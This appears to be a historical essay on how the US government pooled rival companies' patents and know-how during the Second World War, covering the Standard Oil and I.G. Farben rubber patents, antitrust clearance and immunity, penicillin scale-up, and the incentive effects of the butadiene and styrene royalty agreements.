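# Wartime Government Pooling of Rival Industrial Research: Synthetic Rubber, Penicillin and the Precedent for AI

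## Why the government needed competitors to share

During the Second World War the United States government persuaded, paid and sometimes compelled competing companies to share inventions and manufacturing methods. Two of the best-known cases are synthetic rubber and penicillin. The United States needed synthetic rubber because Japan had captured the regions that supplied Americans with natural rubber. Penicillin had cured patients at Oxford, but nobody could make it in useful amounts. The knowledge needed to mass-produce each product was scattered among a few university and government laboratories and companies that were rivals in peacetime, and some of the knowledge about rubber was in Germany.

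### Patents and know-how

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to "make, use and vend" an invention for a limited time. Wyzanski (1945), a federal judge, used this old legal phrase in *Standard Oil Co. v. Markham*, a lawsuit over the rubber patents. The owner can use the invention, sell the patent, or license others to use the invention, usually for a royalty. A company that independently discovers the same process still needs the owner's permission to use it.

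A company with permission to use a process also needs know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make the process work, such as the right temperatures, the impurities that spoil a batch, and what to do when a reactor clogs. Companies keep much of this knowledge secret, and some of it exists only in the experience of the people who run the plant. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a US Senate subcommittee, gives the example of compounding formulas, the recipes for mixing raw rubber with other ingredients. Companies hid such knowledge because they could not patent it.

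A company can therefore have either the right to use a process or the skill to run it without having the other, and both cases occurred in synthetic rubber. By 1940 Standard Oil of New Jersey held American patents on a German synthetic rubber, but I.G. Farben, the German company that had developed it, refused to tell Standard anything about the units in which it made the rubber. In May 1942 Standard offered the government another German process from its portfolio and admitted in the same letter that it had no commercial experience with the process. The tire makers Goodrich and Goodyear had developed synthetic rubbers of their own, but in 1941 Standard served them with notices of patent infringement.

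### The rubber shortage

Japanese forces overran Singapore in February 1942, and by April Japan had cut off 97% of the American supply of natural rubber, according to Field's *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026). The national stock peaked that month at 634,152 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), as the last ships came in. Americans had used 781,259 long tons in 1941, so the stock would last about ten months at that pace, and longer only if civilians went without. About 70% of rubber went into tires, and no other material was a satisfactory substitute. Over the next four calendar years, the country imported little more than half as much rubber in total as it had in 1941 alone.

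Before the war, officials could have stockpiled more natural rubber, subsidized farms of guayule (a desert shrub that yields latex), or built a synthetic rubber industry, but they did little of any of these. The fall of Singapore then ended purchases of natural rubber, and guayule takes four years to mature, so synthetic rubber was the only option left.

Field argues that the government created this problem itself. Field estimates that buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace the entire wartime synthetic output would have cost about $780 million, while building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost roughly $2.16 billion. The stockpiling estimate assumes that the price would have stayed at 20 cents a pound despite such large purchases. Jesse Jones, the federal lending chief who controlled the purchases, later defended his caution by saying that if he had bid the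 price up, growers would have held back their stocks and waited for a higher price. By the spring of 1942, stockpiling was no longer an option.

The government settled on a general-purpose synthetic rubber that the Germans called Buna S and American officials renamed GR-S. Natural rubber consists of small molecules linked into very long chains, and chemists call this linking polymerization. To make GR-S, a plant links butadiene, a gas, with styrene in a ratio of about three to one. A tire company then mixes the GR-S with other ingredients and builds tires from it.

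Different companies understood different parts of this sequence. Butadiene was the hard part, because it had no other commercial use, so almost nobody had made it in bulk. The oil companies proposed to make it from petroleum or natural gas but disagreed about what to start from. Standard wanted to use butylene, a refinery gas also needed for aviation fuel, while others wanted to use butane, which was more plentiful. The chemical company Union Carbide had a process that started from alcohol. Chemical manufacturers already produced styrene commercially, and several, including Dow and Koppers, joined the program. The four big tire companies, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and United States Rubber, did most of the joining of butadiene and styrene. They also had the testing facilities and the compounding recipes. Standard held the patents on the finished rubber.

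The government did not have time to let companies spend years buying licenses from one another and learning the rest by trial, as they might have in peacetime. In January 1942 it announced a target of 400,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year, ten times what it had approved the previous May. Construction had not begun on any of the essential butadiene plants when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Solo adds that, however much they spent, officials could not tell in advance which patents and secret knowledge a plant would need, or assume that the company they picked to run it would have them.

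### How an oil company came to hold the rubber patents

Standard, which neither made nor used rubber, got the patents through its interest in gasoline. In the 1920s its managers worried that oil reserves might run short, and I.G. Farben, a German chemical combine, had worked out how to make gasoline from coal. The two companies began talks in 1926 and signed a series of agreements from 1927 onward. Under the main one, in 1929, Standard's group paid more than $35 million in stock and cash for about four-fifths of the revenue from I.G.'s oil-related patents outside Germany. The companies also agreed that, outside Germany, Standard would keep to oil and I.G. to chemicals.

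Synthetic rubber fell on that border because it was a chemical product that could be made from oil. A 1930 agreement dealt with such cases by creating a jointly owned company, Jasco, to develop new processes "on the basis of equality (50-50)", a phrase the Nuernberg Military Tribunal later quoted. By Solo's account, though, the side that contributed a process was to keep five-eighths of the proceeds. I.G.'s older method of making butadiene started from coal and limestone, so the partners treated it as outside the agreement. Once I.G. developed methods that started from oil and gas, the agreement covered its rubber work. I.G.'s chemists went on to develop Buna S, and from 1938 German experts traveled to the United States with test data and sample tires to interest the American tire companies.

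Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Later that month, representatives of Standard and I.G. met at The Hague and divided their joint property by territory. In December, I.G. delivered to Jasco the assignments of the American, Canadian, British and French Buna patents. On paper, an American oil company now controlled the most important synthetic rubber patents in the United States.

Wyzanski concluded after the war that the Hague memorandum misstated what the parties had agreed, and that I.G. had kept the real interest in the Buna patents. On appeal, *Standard Oil Co. v. Clark* (Clark, 1947) upheld the finding that the transfers to Standard were a sham, designed to put the property out of reach if the United States entered the war and seized German assets. These rulings came too late to help the tire companies in 1941. Firestone and United States Rubber had taken licenses from Standard,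 and Goodrich and Goodyear, after receiving infringement notices, eventually accepted Buna S as well.

Standard had tried to organize the industry privately. In January 1940 it proposed a single company to hold the basic patents, do the research and make the rubber. Standard would own 51% of the common stock and offer the rest to the tire makers. It dropped the plan three months later, ostensibly because it could not have survived an antitrust suit. The fear was reasonable, since the new company would have had a near-monopoly. Standard then suggested a cross-license, under which each company would let the others use its patents and Standard would receive most of the shared royalties. In *Standard Oil Company (Indiana) v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court had described such exchanges as frequently necessary, though illegal when they form part of a larger plan to control a market.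 Standard set this idea aside too, in favor of a government program. Solo regards the joint company as the only prospect there ever was of a privately developed general-purpose rubber industry in America, which would mean that the government program did not displace a working private arrangement.

### The penicillin shortage

The obstacle with penicillin was low yield. Alexander Fleming, a London bacteriologist, noticed in 1928 that a mold in one of his dishes was killing the bacteria around it, but he could not isolate the substance responsible. A group at Oxford under Howard Florey isolated it after 1939. To do this, the group had to process up to 500 liters of mold broth a week and grew the mold in baths, bedpans and milk churns, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

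In February 1941 Florey's group at Oxford gave penicillin to its first patient, a policeman with abscesses spreading through his body. He improved markedly within a day, but the supply ran out and he died. Other patients did well. The group now had good evidence from a handful of cases that the drug worked, but it could not make enough for proper trials, let alone for an army. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017), the United States did not have enough penicillin in 1941 to treat one person.

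British drug companies were busy with other war work, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mold to America that summer, along with a method of extracting the drug and their results in patients. They lacked experience of growing microbes on an industrial scale, which the US Department of Agriculture had at its Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Within months the Peoria staff had raised the yield about tenfold by feeding the mold corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling corn. They also judged that penicillin would in future be made by submerged fermentation, in which the mold grows throughout a stirred, aerated tank. The Oxford group had grown it as a film on the surface of many small vessels. The Oxford strain produced only traces of penicillin in a tank, so somebody had to find a better one. The department's mold expert, Charles Thom, found only one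 other strain that made any penicillin among the 1,000 in his collection.

The drug companies had the rest of what was needed. Merck, Squibb and Lilly had all done some penicillin research before Florey arrived, and Pfizer had spent two decades making citric acid by fermentation. Lederle sent a scientist to the first government meeting on penicillin, in October 1941. But Florey came away from his first round of visits disappointed. A company might have hesitated because the evidence from patients was still thin and because an expensive fermentation plant could become worthless if a chemist found a way to synthesize penicillin.

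### What a government can combine

Three federal bodies did the most to bring these companies together. The government founded the Rubber Reserve Company on June 28, 1940, as a subsidiary of its lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The National Archives' *Records of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* lists its original task as buying and distributing rubber. It later managed the synthetic rubber program, while a sister corporation financed plant construction. *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) on June 28, 1941. The OSRD contracted war research out to companies and universities, and its medical committee took up penicillin. The War Production Board (WPB), created in January 1942, allocated scarce materials across the economy and took charge of expanding penicillin production in 1943.

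A government that wants rivals to combine their work can do several quite different things:

- It can get patent owners to license one another, or to put their patents into a pool that all members may use on agreed terms. Each company is then free of lawsuits but learns nothing that its rivals have kept secret.
- It can arrange an exchange of know-how, through reports, drawings, samples and visits by engineers. This is harder to enforce, because an outsider can't easily tell what a company has held back.
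- It can assign research tasks, so that one laboratory takes one problem and a second laboratory another. Companies then give up some say over what their own scientists work on.
- It can merge the organizations or take them over, and put their staff, equipment and plans under one management.

In rubber and penicillin, officials mostly licensed patents (beginning, for rubber, with an agreement of December 1941), arranged exchanges of know-how and assigned research, while leaving the companies separate. The government owned the rubber plants, but private companies chose the processes, built the factories and ran them for a fee. For penicillin, according to the American Chemical Society, the War Production Board gave selected firms priority for building materials and controlled where the finished drug went, and Pfizer opened the first commercial plant for large-scale submerged fermentation.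 Gaynes's statement that the government "took over all penicillin production" when the country entered the war is too strong if it suggests that the state absorbed the producers.

Officials considered going further in February 1942, when the federal office that coordinated the oil industry proposed getting butadiene quickly by treating the refineries as if they were one enterprise. The plan called for dismantling equipment at some refineries, rebuilding it at others, and moving half-processed material between plants under central direction. The Rubber Reserve Company had nobody capable of running such a scheme and did not want to hand its powers to an agency that could. It never accepted the plan but, according to Solo, never quite rejected it.

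## How the law allowed and compelled cooperation between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a crime for companies to combine in restraint of trade. The Justice Department could prosecute them or ask a court to break up the combination, and an injured competitor could sue for three times its losses. A company in the rubber program would be exchanging processes and dividing up work with its competitors, which rivals can do to shut out other companies or hold down output. Standard Oil of New Jersey said it dropped its joint rubber company in 1940 because it feared an antitrust suit.

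Rivals that cooperated risked prosecution. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had been investigating the makers of strategic materials since before the war. *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, which Hamilton wrote in early 1942 as head of the division's national defense section, listed cases over aluminum, magnesium, machine tools, dyes and military optical instruments. In many cases, an American company had agreed with a German one to divide world markets. Meanwhile, the Office of Production Management (OPM), which directed war production until the WPB replaced it in January 1942, was urging manufacturers to meet and plan together. Time magazine reported in 1941 that many a manufacturer who tried to follow the OPM's lead had "imagined Arnold's hot breath on his neck".

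### The Justice Department's promise of 1941

Attorney General Robert Jackson answered this worry on April 29, 1941, in identical letters to the OPM's general counsel and the head of the price-control agency. A magnesium case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *U. S. vs. Aluminum Co., of America, et al* preserves the full text as an exhibit. Jackson conceded that some of the steps rearmament required would "probably constitute violations of the antitrust laws" if companies arranged them privately for their own advantage. He did not think companies broke the law when they acted under public direction and for a public purpose. He then laid down a procedure:

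1. The agency decided whether it needed an industry committee and how to choose one. Jackson suggested only that the committee should represent the whole industry.
2. The committee gathered information and made recommendations. It could not set policy for the industry or press any company to comply.
3. The agency cleared the general character of a joint plan with the Justice Department.
4. The agency sent its specific requests to companies in writing, after its own general counsel had approved them. These requests did not have to go back to the Justice Department.
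5. A company that complied in good faith would not face prosecution. The department could still ask a court to stop a practice that it found contrary to the public interest, if the company persisted after a warning.

By early 1942, according to Hamilton, a WPB official called and chaired every committee meeting, and the board kept full minutes. Industry representatives could meet on their own only to prepare information or advice that the board had requested.

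This arrangement was weak because Jackson could promise only what his own department would do. A competitor left out of a patent exchange could still sue for damages. The first rubber patent agreement was signed during this period, on December 19, 1941, and the antitrust enforcers seem to have wanted it. Time credited it largely to "nudges from the Department of Justice".

Officials used the same clearance across much of the economy. Hamilton records that they applied it to cross-licensing among aircraft makers, more efficient production of ammonia, cuts in automobile output, and groups of small manufacturers that pooled their facilities to win war contracts. In June 1941 Jackson extended it to the Petroleum Coordinator, the federal office that made recommendations to the oil industry. Aviation-fuel refiners came under that office, but Hamilton lists no specific aviation-fuel plan among the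 matters cleared. The judgment in the magnesium case expressly exempted anything the companies did in good faith under Jackson's letter.

### The immunity statute of 1942

The U.S. Congress (1942) put the protection into law on June 11, 1942, in the twelfth and last section of an act mainly about helping small businesses get war work. The chairman of the WPB first had to request or approve the joint action in writing, then consult the Attorney General and certify to him in writing that the action was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". After that, neither the government nor private parties could take a company to court under the antitrust laws for what it did or didn't do to comply, so a company could safely agree to stop making something. The antitrust laws still applied to anything else the company did with its rivals.

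The statute moved power from the Justice Department to the production officials. Under Jackson's letter, the department had to clear the general plan and could go to court if a plan turned out badly. Under the statute, the WPB chairman had to consult the Attorney General but did not need his consent. Congress used publicity as a check, requiring the Attorney General to publish every certificate in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and to report to Congress at least once every 120 days. He published the details of the plan behind a certificate only when he thought this served the public interest.

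The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time by notifying the Attorney General, but companies then lost immunity only for what they did afterward. The section was to lapse six months after the war, or sooner if Congress or the president chose, and acts already done under a certificate would stay immune. A company that has shown a rival how its process works cannot take the knowledge back, so immunity that could be removed retroactively would have been of little use. The U.S. Code's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012) records that Congress repealed the section on July 25, 1947, almost two years after the fighting ended.

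The companies that signed the patent agreement of December 1941 or the styrene agreement of March 1942 did so before the statute was passed, with only the Justice Department's assurance. The tire companies' agreement on compounding, in July 1942, and the general butadiene agreement, in September, followed the statute.

### The case against Standard Oil

Clearance and immunity made it safe for companies to share research but did not require them to. To compel sharing, the government could sue a company, seize enemy-owned patents, or use an invention without permission and pay for it later.

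The armed services had reason to dislike lawsuits, which took up the time of executives they needed. On March 20, 1942, Arnold, the Attorney General and the secretaries of War and the Navy agreed on a procedure, which Hamilton reprints. If either secretary stated in writing that a case would seriously interfere with the war effort, the Attorney General would postpone it, but could appeal to the president. Postponement did not exonerate the defendant, and the procedure did not apply to cases of actual fraud against the government.

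Five days later the Justice Department filed a criminal charge and a civil complaint against Standard in the federal court in New Jersey. The court entered a consent decree the same day. A consent decree is a court order whose terms the two sides have settled between themselves, so there was no trial to interfere with production. Wyzanski set out its main provisions in his 1945 opinion:

- With minor exceptions, all arrangements between Standard and I.G. Farben were unlawful, and Standard had to stop carrying them out.
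- Standard had to transfer its rights in the patents that the decree covered to two of its affiliates. One was Jasco, which held the patents on Buna rubber.
- The affiliates had to license the patents to all applicants, for any use. The licenses were free during the war emergency. Afterward they could carry royalties, which the Attorney General would supervise and the court would control.
- Standard could not account to I.G. for money that it received under the forbidden agreements.
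- The decree left the parties' other property rights as they were.

None of these provisions required Standard to teach a licensee how to run a process. The decree also did not cover the tire companies' patents or other oil companies' processes, so the government still needed agreements with those companies. Three weeks later the main magnesium producers accepted similar terms. During the emergency they had to license their patents on making the metal without charge, except that they could charge a reasonable royalty to an applicant who refused to share patents in return.

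Standard's reputation also suffered. Arnold told a Senate committee under Harry Truman that the company was to blame for the rubber shortage, and Truman shouted "Treason!", according to Time's *Dinner-Table Treason*. The New Republic's *Standard Oil Axis Ally* quotes the core of Arnold's testimony, which was that in 1938 Standard had sent I.G. information about butyl, a synthetic rubber Standard's chemists had developed, while the German government was refusing to release Buna rubber to the United States. That year Frank Howard, the Standard executive who dealt with I.G., wrote that the company could only "loyally" preserve the restrictions its German partners had put on it. At the end of May Arnold added that Standard had misled the committee about these ties, according to the news report *New Charges Against Standard Oil*. In August the company's president, William Farish, went to Washington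 to clear its name, according to Time's *Standard's Day* (1942).

Wendell Berge, who headed the Antitrust Division at the end of the war, gave the division's view in *Cartels* (1946). He argued that I.G. had stifled American work on synthetic rubber and obtained American know-how without giving up a significant detail of its own. I.G. did withhold its know-how, but that does not show that Standard caused the rubber shortage. In January 1939 Howard visited military planners to ask about their interest in rubber, and Standard's research director then briefed them on Buna and butyl. Howard found no plan for the loss of natural rubber. Solo takes this from Howard's memoir, and Wyzanski did not find Howard a credible witness about the company's later dealings with I.G. Even so, Standard's contracts did not contribute to officials' failure to build up a large stockpile of natural rubber.

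### Taking patents

At 2:15 p.m. on the day of the consent decree, about two hours before the court entered it, the Alien Property Custodian, the official who took over enemy property in the United States, served Standard with his Vesting Order No. 1. According to the summary in the National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)*, the order covered I.G.'s interests in Jasco and its sister company and all the patents that either company held. Wyzanski read the order more narrowly, as taking only whatever rights I.G. itself had in those patents.

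The difference mattered because nobody yet knew for certain what I.G. owned. Standard insisted that the 1939 transfer of the Buna patents was genuine. The Custodian joined the New Jersey case and consented to the decree, so licensing could go ahead whether the patents belonged to him or to Standard. In 1944 the Custodian issued a second order claiming full title, and Standard sued to get the property back. The trial court returned what Standard had acquired before its wartime deals with I.G., but refused to return most of the rest. Clark did not decide the appeal until September 1947, five and a half years after the seizure and two years after the war. The rubber program did not have to wait, because in 1943 Standard gave the Rubber Reserve Company a free license to Standard's Buna S patents for the life of the patents.

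The government could also use patents that belonged to Americans. Under a law of 1910, which Congress extended to government contractors in 1918, a patent owner could not get a court order to stop work for the United States and could only sue for reasonable compensation in the Court of Claims. A patent owner therefore could not have shut down a plant making rubber for the government. In 1942 some senators wanted to go further. The Chicago Tribune reported that Robert La Follette, Joseph O'Mahoney and Homer Bone, who chaired the Senate patents committee, testified in favor of a patent seizure bill.

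### Why officials negotiated

Under these powers, the government could have taken every patent it needed for synthetic rubber and left the owners to claim payment in court. Solo says only that the companies "would have strongly resisted" this, but the rest of the history suggests why their resistance mattered. The government depended on the same companies to build and run its plants, and it could not seize their know-how. A company fighting the government over its patents would have had little reason to share that know-how.

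Officials could instead have required everyone in the program to pool their patents at once and let arbitrators set the royalties later, when experience had shown which inventions were useful. Waiting to set royalties made some sense, since in early 1942 nobody knew which butadiene process would work best. But the plan was unattractive to both sides, because companies would have had to hand over their patents, and the government to build an industry, before either knew what the royalties would be.

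The government therefore negotiated, offering fixed terms in advance, with a flat royalty in some agreements and free licenses in others. According to Solo, it wanted to limit what it would have to pay, protect the resale value of its plants by securing the patents and know-how for later buyers, and obtain rights in the research it financed. When several companies had a claim to the same royalty, officials let them divide the money themselves. Officials also let the companies arrange most of the exchange of technical information. Solo thinks the agency concentrated on its royalty bill because it lacked the technical competence to do much else.

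The agreements were only partly voluntary. Standard signed in December 1941, while the Antitrust Division was investigating it. Three months later it accepted a decree that would have forced it to license the Buna patents anyway, and other companies could see what had happened to it.

### Who was steering the rubber program?

By the summer of 1942 Arnold was attacking the program itself. In July he wrote a memorandum that the Attorney General later submitted to the Rubber Survey Committee. President Roosevelt had appointed this three-member panel on August 6 to review the program, after vetoing a bill Congress had just passed to have an independent agency make synthetic rubber from farm products.

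In an argument that Solo reprints in summary, Arnold said butadiene was so scarce that the finished plants at Goodyear and Goodrich could run at only 10% of capacity, and that the main methods for making more were untested. He said officials were rejecting alternatives from outside Standard's circle even when they needed less scarce material. He attributed these decisions to officials with ties to Catalytic Research Associates (CRA), a patent pool that eight companies had formed in August 1939 to share methods of refining oil. Standard, Shell and I.G. were members. Arnold charged that whenever experts disagreed, the decision went Standard's way, and that outsiders got contracts only after public pressure. He thought the group wanted to control the industry after the war and to hide its past obstruction of synthetic rubber.

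Solo's best example was alcohol. In April 1942 the plan called for about 700,000 tons of GR-S a year, nearly all from petroleum or natural gas, with only 40,000 tons from alcohol. Officials said alcohol was in short supply. Then a Senate committee under Guy Gillette, with farm-state support, began asking questions. In early May the WPB raised its estimate of annual U.S. alcohol capacity from 280 million to 540 million gallons, and by the end of the month it had increased alcohol's share of the program to 220,000 tons. Solo could not explain how so much capacity had gone unnoticed.

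The chemist Chaim Weizmann, whom Winston Churchill had sent to help, had a similar experience when he offered a process for making butadiene from grain and a technical committee brushed him off. Weizmann blamed the oil companies. Solo does not endorse that explanation, but he found no sign that anyone competent had ever evaluated the proposal.

Arnold was more careful in his conclusions than in his charges. He claimed "at the very least" an appearance of improper influence, and for the stronger accusations he cited "a substantial amount of circumstantial evidence". He wanted experts with no ties to Standard's group to check the program, and did not ask for a grand jury. He argued that the check would be worthwhile even if he was wrong, because it would calm the businessmen who believed that partisans were rejecting their proposals.

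Solo accepts most of Arnold's facts. A few large firms had the styrene contracts, the four big tire companies had the plants that made the finished rubber, and people from the CRA companies held powerful posts in the war agencies. But he finds no conspiracy in the record. He writes that the companies "dominated the program because they had created it". No government agency had taken the initiative, and by 1942 none could judge what the companies had built.

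Solo observes that the engineers disagreed strictly along company lines. He knew of no Standard engineer who had weighed the evidence and come out for the rival Houdry process, and no engineer at Sun Oil who preferred Standard's. His explanation does not require bad faith. The engineers were all competent, but each had learned to judge a process by what suited his own company. According to an August 1942 memorandum written for the Rubber Survey Committee, the engineering firms that designed the plants did not want to displease the oil companies, because they expected future work from them and only one job from the government. Oil engineers also built for the long term, with generous safety margins, when the government wanted plants that were quick to build and used little steel.

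The evidence fits Solo's account at least as well as Arnold's. Standard, Shell, M. W. Kellogg and Universal Oil Products all belonged to the CRA and took part in the wartime agreement on making butadiene from oil. Arnold could cite this as proof of an inner circle, but the four companies also had relevant processes. Alcohol is harder for Solo to explain, because officials had the wrong figure for a basic quantity and corrected it only under political pressure. That could have been favoritism, or the agency may have taken its figures from people who had no reason to look for more alcohol.

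On either account, antitrust clearance did not guarantee an independent judgment of the industry's plans. Jackson had insisted that the decision about what the public interest required "shall not be made by the industry itself", and the 1942 statute also required a public official to find that joint action was necessary. But an official who could not evaluate a butadiene process could satisfy both rules by signing what the companies' engineers recommended.

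## How the rubber patents were pooled and paid for

The companies in the rubber program shared their patents through separate agreements for the finished rubber (GR-S), each of its two ingredients (butadiene and styrene), the tire makers' compounding recipes and several specialty rubbers. Solo describes two main arrangements. For GR-S, compounding and butyl, patent owners licensed the government's Rubber Reserve Company, which extended the rights to the companies running its plants. For butadiene and styrene, the companies agreed to license one another instead of the government, which paid them a small fixed royalty to divide among themselves. A company could therefore use a rival's invention for free when making GR-S, but could lose income by using one to make butadiene or styrene.

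### Free licenses for the finished rubber

Standard and the four big tire companies made the first agreement with the Rubber Reserve Company on December 19, 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It gave them royalty-free licenses for Buna S and set up a committee for the five companies to exchange technical information. The Rubber Reserve Company could pass that information to other companies running plants for it if they shared their own in return. The companies with patents on butadiene and styrene did not come to terms until 1942, so Time's report that "all U.S. owners" had pooled their patents on December 19 was too broad.

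The Custodian's seizure of the Buna patents in March 1942 complicated this arrangement. A company learning to make GR-S might have to pay royalties after the war but did not yet know to whom.

Standard's free license of 1943 removed most of this risk. It allowed the Rubber Reserve Company to issue "perpetual free licenses" to everyone who cooperated in the war program and offered similar licenses in return. According to Clark's summary, the trial court's final judgment of 1946 left Standard's group with only limited powers to license the patents of Jasco, the joint company that held the Buna rights. In the court's view, Standard did not own most of the rights it had given away, but this did not affect the plants because the Custodian had also agreed to free wartime licensing.

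The Rubber Reserve Company also signed direct agreements with many other participants. Each company licensed its own patents on making general-purpose buna rubber, received free use of the buna patents that the Rubber Reserve Company could license, and promised to share technical information under a uniform system. A newcomer with few patents therefore gave up little. In the summer of 1942 the government brought in General Tire and two cooperatives of smaller rubber firms, and authorized each of the three to build and run a plant with a capacity of 30,000 tons a year.

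Solo dates the end of the GR-S exchange to 1946, but a footnote reproduces a fuller account from a 1950 report by John Steelman, an assistant to the president. Anyone who bought a government GR-S plant could use what the signers of the December 1941 agreement had invented before March 2, 1946, without royalty and for the life of the patents. A buyer from outside the group had to license its own patents to the signers in exchange. Outsiders could also license inventions that a signer made at its own expense between March 2, 1946, and March 31, 1949, but they had to pay a reasonable royalty. After that, the agreement no longer required the signers to share.

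On July 3, 1942, the four tire companies made a similar agreement on compounding. Each licensed its compounding patents to the Rubber Reserve Company, which licensed them to the other three, and nobody paid royalties. A technical committee exchanged information and advised the government. Solo doesn't report an end date or any terms for newcomers.

Standard kept more for itself in butyl, its own invention. Under an agreement of May 15, 1942, it licensed the Rubber Reserve Company and its operators to use every butyl invention Standard made until six months after hostilities ended. The licenses were free during the war. Afterward, licensees would pay 5% of net sales until total butyl output passed 100,000 long tons, 4% until it passed 200,000, and 3% after that. Standard would also supply technical information for "reasonable compensation".

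By 1950 the buyer of a government butyl plant would have paid the lowest royalty rate, 3%. The buyer would also have had to license any comparable butyl patents to Standard for free, and Standard could extend that license to its other licensees. The butyl agreement ended in 1952. Standard kept its postwar royalties on butyl, where no one else claimed the patents. It had given them up on Buna S, where its title was in dispute and a court had already ordered it to license.

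The government made separate deals with du Pont for neoprene and with the Thiokol Corporation for thiokol, both specialty rubbers. It agreed to pay royalties to Goodyear, United States Rubber and du Pont for particular patents or materials. When it financed a company's research, it required the company to grant it free rights to any resulting inventions in the synthetic rubber field.

### A fixed royalty for butadiene and styrene

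Under the styrene agreement that oil and chemical companies signed on March 4, 1942, the Rubber Reserve Company paid each producer an eighth of a cent for every pound of styrene, on top of the cost of production. The companies did not license Rubber Reserve itself to use their patents. The payment covered all the patents a producer might use, including patents on future inventions. If a producer used another company's process, that company could claim part of the payment.

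Companies were supposed to settle these claims among themselves. If they failed, they could turn to the technical adviser, through whom they also had to request one another's technical information. If he could not get them to agree, an arbitrator would decide. The two companies could choose the arbitrator jointly, or the senior judge of the federal appeals court in Washington would choose one. A settlement applied only while the agreement lasted, so a company could accept a low share during the war without setting a precedent for peacetime.

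The general butadiene agreement followed the same plan and set the same royalty, an eighth of a cent a pound. Rubber Reserve described its purpose as providing "a limited fund" for settling claims between companies. The signers promised newcomers who ran government-built plants licenses on reasonable terms, no worse than those they offered anyone else. They would license patents on by-products separately.

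The date of this agreement is uncertain. Solo gives September 5, 1942 in his main text, but Steelman gives February 5, 1942, with an amendment in November 1943. Congress passed the antitrust immunity statute between those two dates, in June 1942, so if Steelman is right, the butadiene companies signed with only the Justice Department's assurance, as the styrene companies did. Steelman gives the same February date for a narrower agreement among the oil companies, and says the parties amended that one in October 1942. Solo writes that the general agreement "was completed" in September, so the companies may have finished it then and made it effective from February, though neither Solo nor Steelman confirms this.

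The narrower agreement covered the oil industry's methods of making butadiene, mainly catalytic dehydrogenation, which uses a catalyst to remove hydrogen from petroleum gases. The parties were the Rubber Reserve Company, Standard, Universal Oil Products, Shell (with M. W. Kellogg) and Phillips Petroleum (with the Lummus Company). The oil companies licensed one another without royalties, and each gave technical information directly to those it licensed.

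The oil companies would also license new producers at the Rubber Reserve Company's request. Royalties were lowest on wartime production for the government and highest on production for private use or sale. A new producer paid an eighth of a cent a pound on butadiene made for the government while the general agreement lasted, and three-sixteenths of a cent afterward. It paid three-eighths of a cent on butadiene it used itself or sold elsewhere. It also had to license its own patents to the oil companies for free. For styrene, the operator of a government-built plant paid an eighth of a cent on government orders during the agreement, about 2.5% of cost or sale price on later government orders, and 5% of the sale price on styrene for anyone else.

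The styrene agreement ended in 1948 and the butadiene agreement in 1952. Both had been due to lapse when the national emergency ended. President Roosevelt had proclaimed the emergency in May 1941, and it legally outlasted the fighting. Licenses that companies had already obtained under the agreements remained valid for the life of the patents.

### Why a better process could cost an operator money

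Solo argues that the butadiene and styrene agreements gave operators a financial reason to avoid using one another's inventions. He makes the argument in words, but simple algebra shows where the problem lay.

Suppose that an operator makes *q* pounds a year. The government repays all its costs and adds an operating fee of *f* and a royalty of *r* for each pound. Let *s* be the share of the royalty that other companies can claim because the plant uses their processes. If the plant uses only the operator's own processes, *s* is 0. If it relies entirely on other companies' processes, *s* is 1. The operator's yearly income, after costs, is:

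*q*[*f* + *r*(1 − *s*)]

The formula leaves out the cost of making a pound because the government pays it, whatever it is. The operator therefore earns nothing by cutting costs. When the operator uses more of its rivals' technology, *s* rises and its income falls. If it switches entirely from its own process to a rival's, it loses the whole royalty, *qr*.

For example, a plant might make 100 million pounds of butadiene a year with its operator's own process. At an eighth of a cent a pound, the operator would earn $125,000 a year in royalties. If it switched to a rival's process that saved one cent a pound, the government would save $1 million a year, but the $125,000 would go to the rival. The operator's fee on every pound would still keep it from running at a loss, but it would have no financial reason to switch, and it would have to rebuild part of the plant and retrain its staff.

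The same switch would affect the operator differently under other contracts, assuming that output stayed the same:

| Terms of the contract | Change in the operator's yearly income |
|---|---|
| Costs repaid, royalty divided according to use | −$125,000 |
| Costs repaid, all licenses free | No change |
| Costs repaid, royalty divided, operator keeps 20% of the saving | +$75,000 |
| Fixed price per pound, operator pays the rival an eighth of a cent | +$875,000 |

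The royalty became an obstacle because the government took the entire saving and left the operator to pay the royalty. A company that sold butadiene at a fixed price and kept the saving would gladly pay an eighth of a cent to save a whole cent. In this example, the government could have solved the problem by letting the operator keep more than an eighth of the saving.

The rival would have gained the $125,000 that the operator lost, so it had some reason to promote its process, but the companies as a group would have earned no more than before. To compensate the operator fully, the rival would have had to return the entire royalty, and it would have gained nothing for teaching a competitor to run its process.

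Solo's argument needs a qualification, because the operator's income also depended on output. An operator could earn more with a rival's process, despite losing the royalty, if the process raised output enough. With an operating fee of half a cent a pound, for instance, output would have to rise by more than 25%. In 1943, when the country was desperately short of rubber, the government wanted volume more than low costs, and its contracts rewarded volume. They gave operators much less reason to adopt a process that mainly saved labor or raw material.

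Solo also grants that companies had motives other than the royalty. An operator that hoped to buy its plant after the war might want the plant to be efficient. But it would also want the plant to depend on the operator's own patents, because other companies would then find it harder to buy and run. Even without the royalty, the operator would have had this reason to avoid a rival's process.

### Where the royalty mattered in practice

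Within the rubber program, the penalty for using a rival's process could apply only to butadiene and styrene. GR-S itself was royalty-free, although Solo sometimes writes as if the government paid a divided royalty on every pound of rubber. Because *r* was zero in the formula, the operator of a GR-S plant lost no royalty by adopting a competitor's method, though it still gained nothing by reducing costs. The tire companies' compounding patents were also free, and butyl had only one important patent owner.

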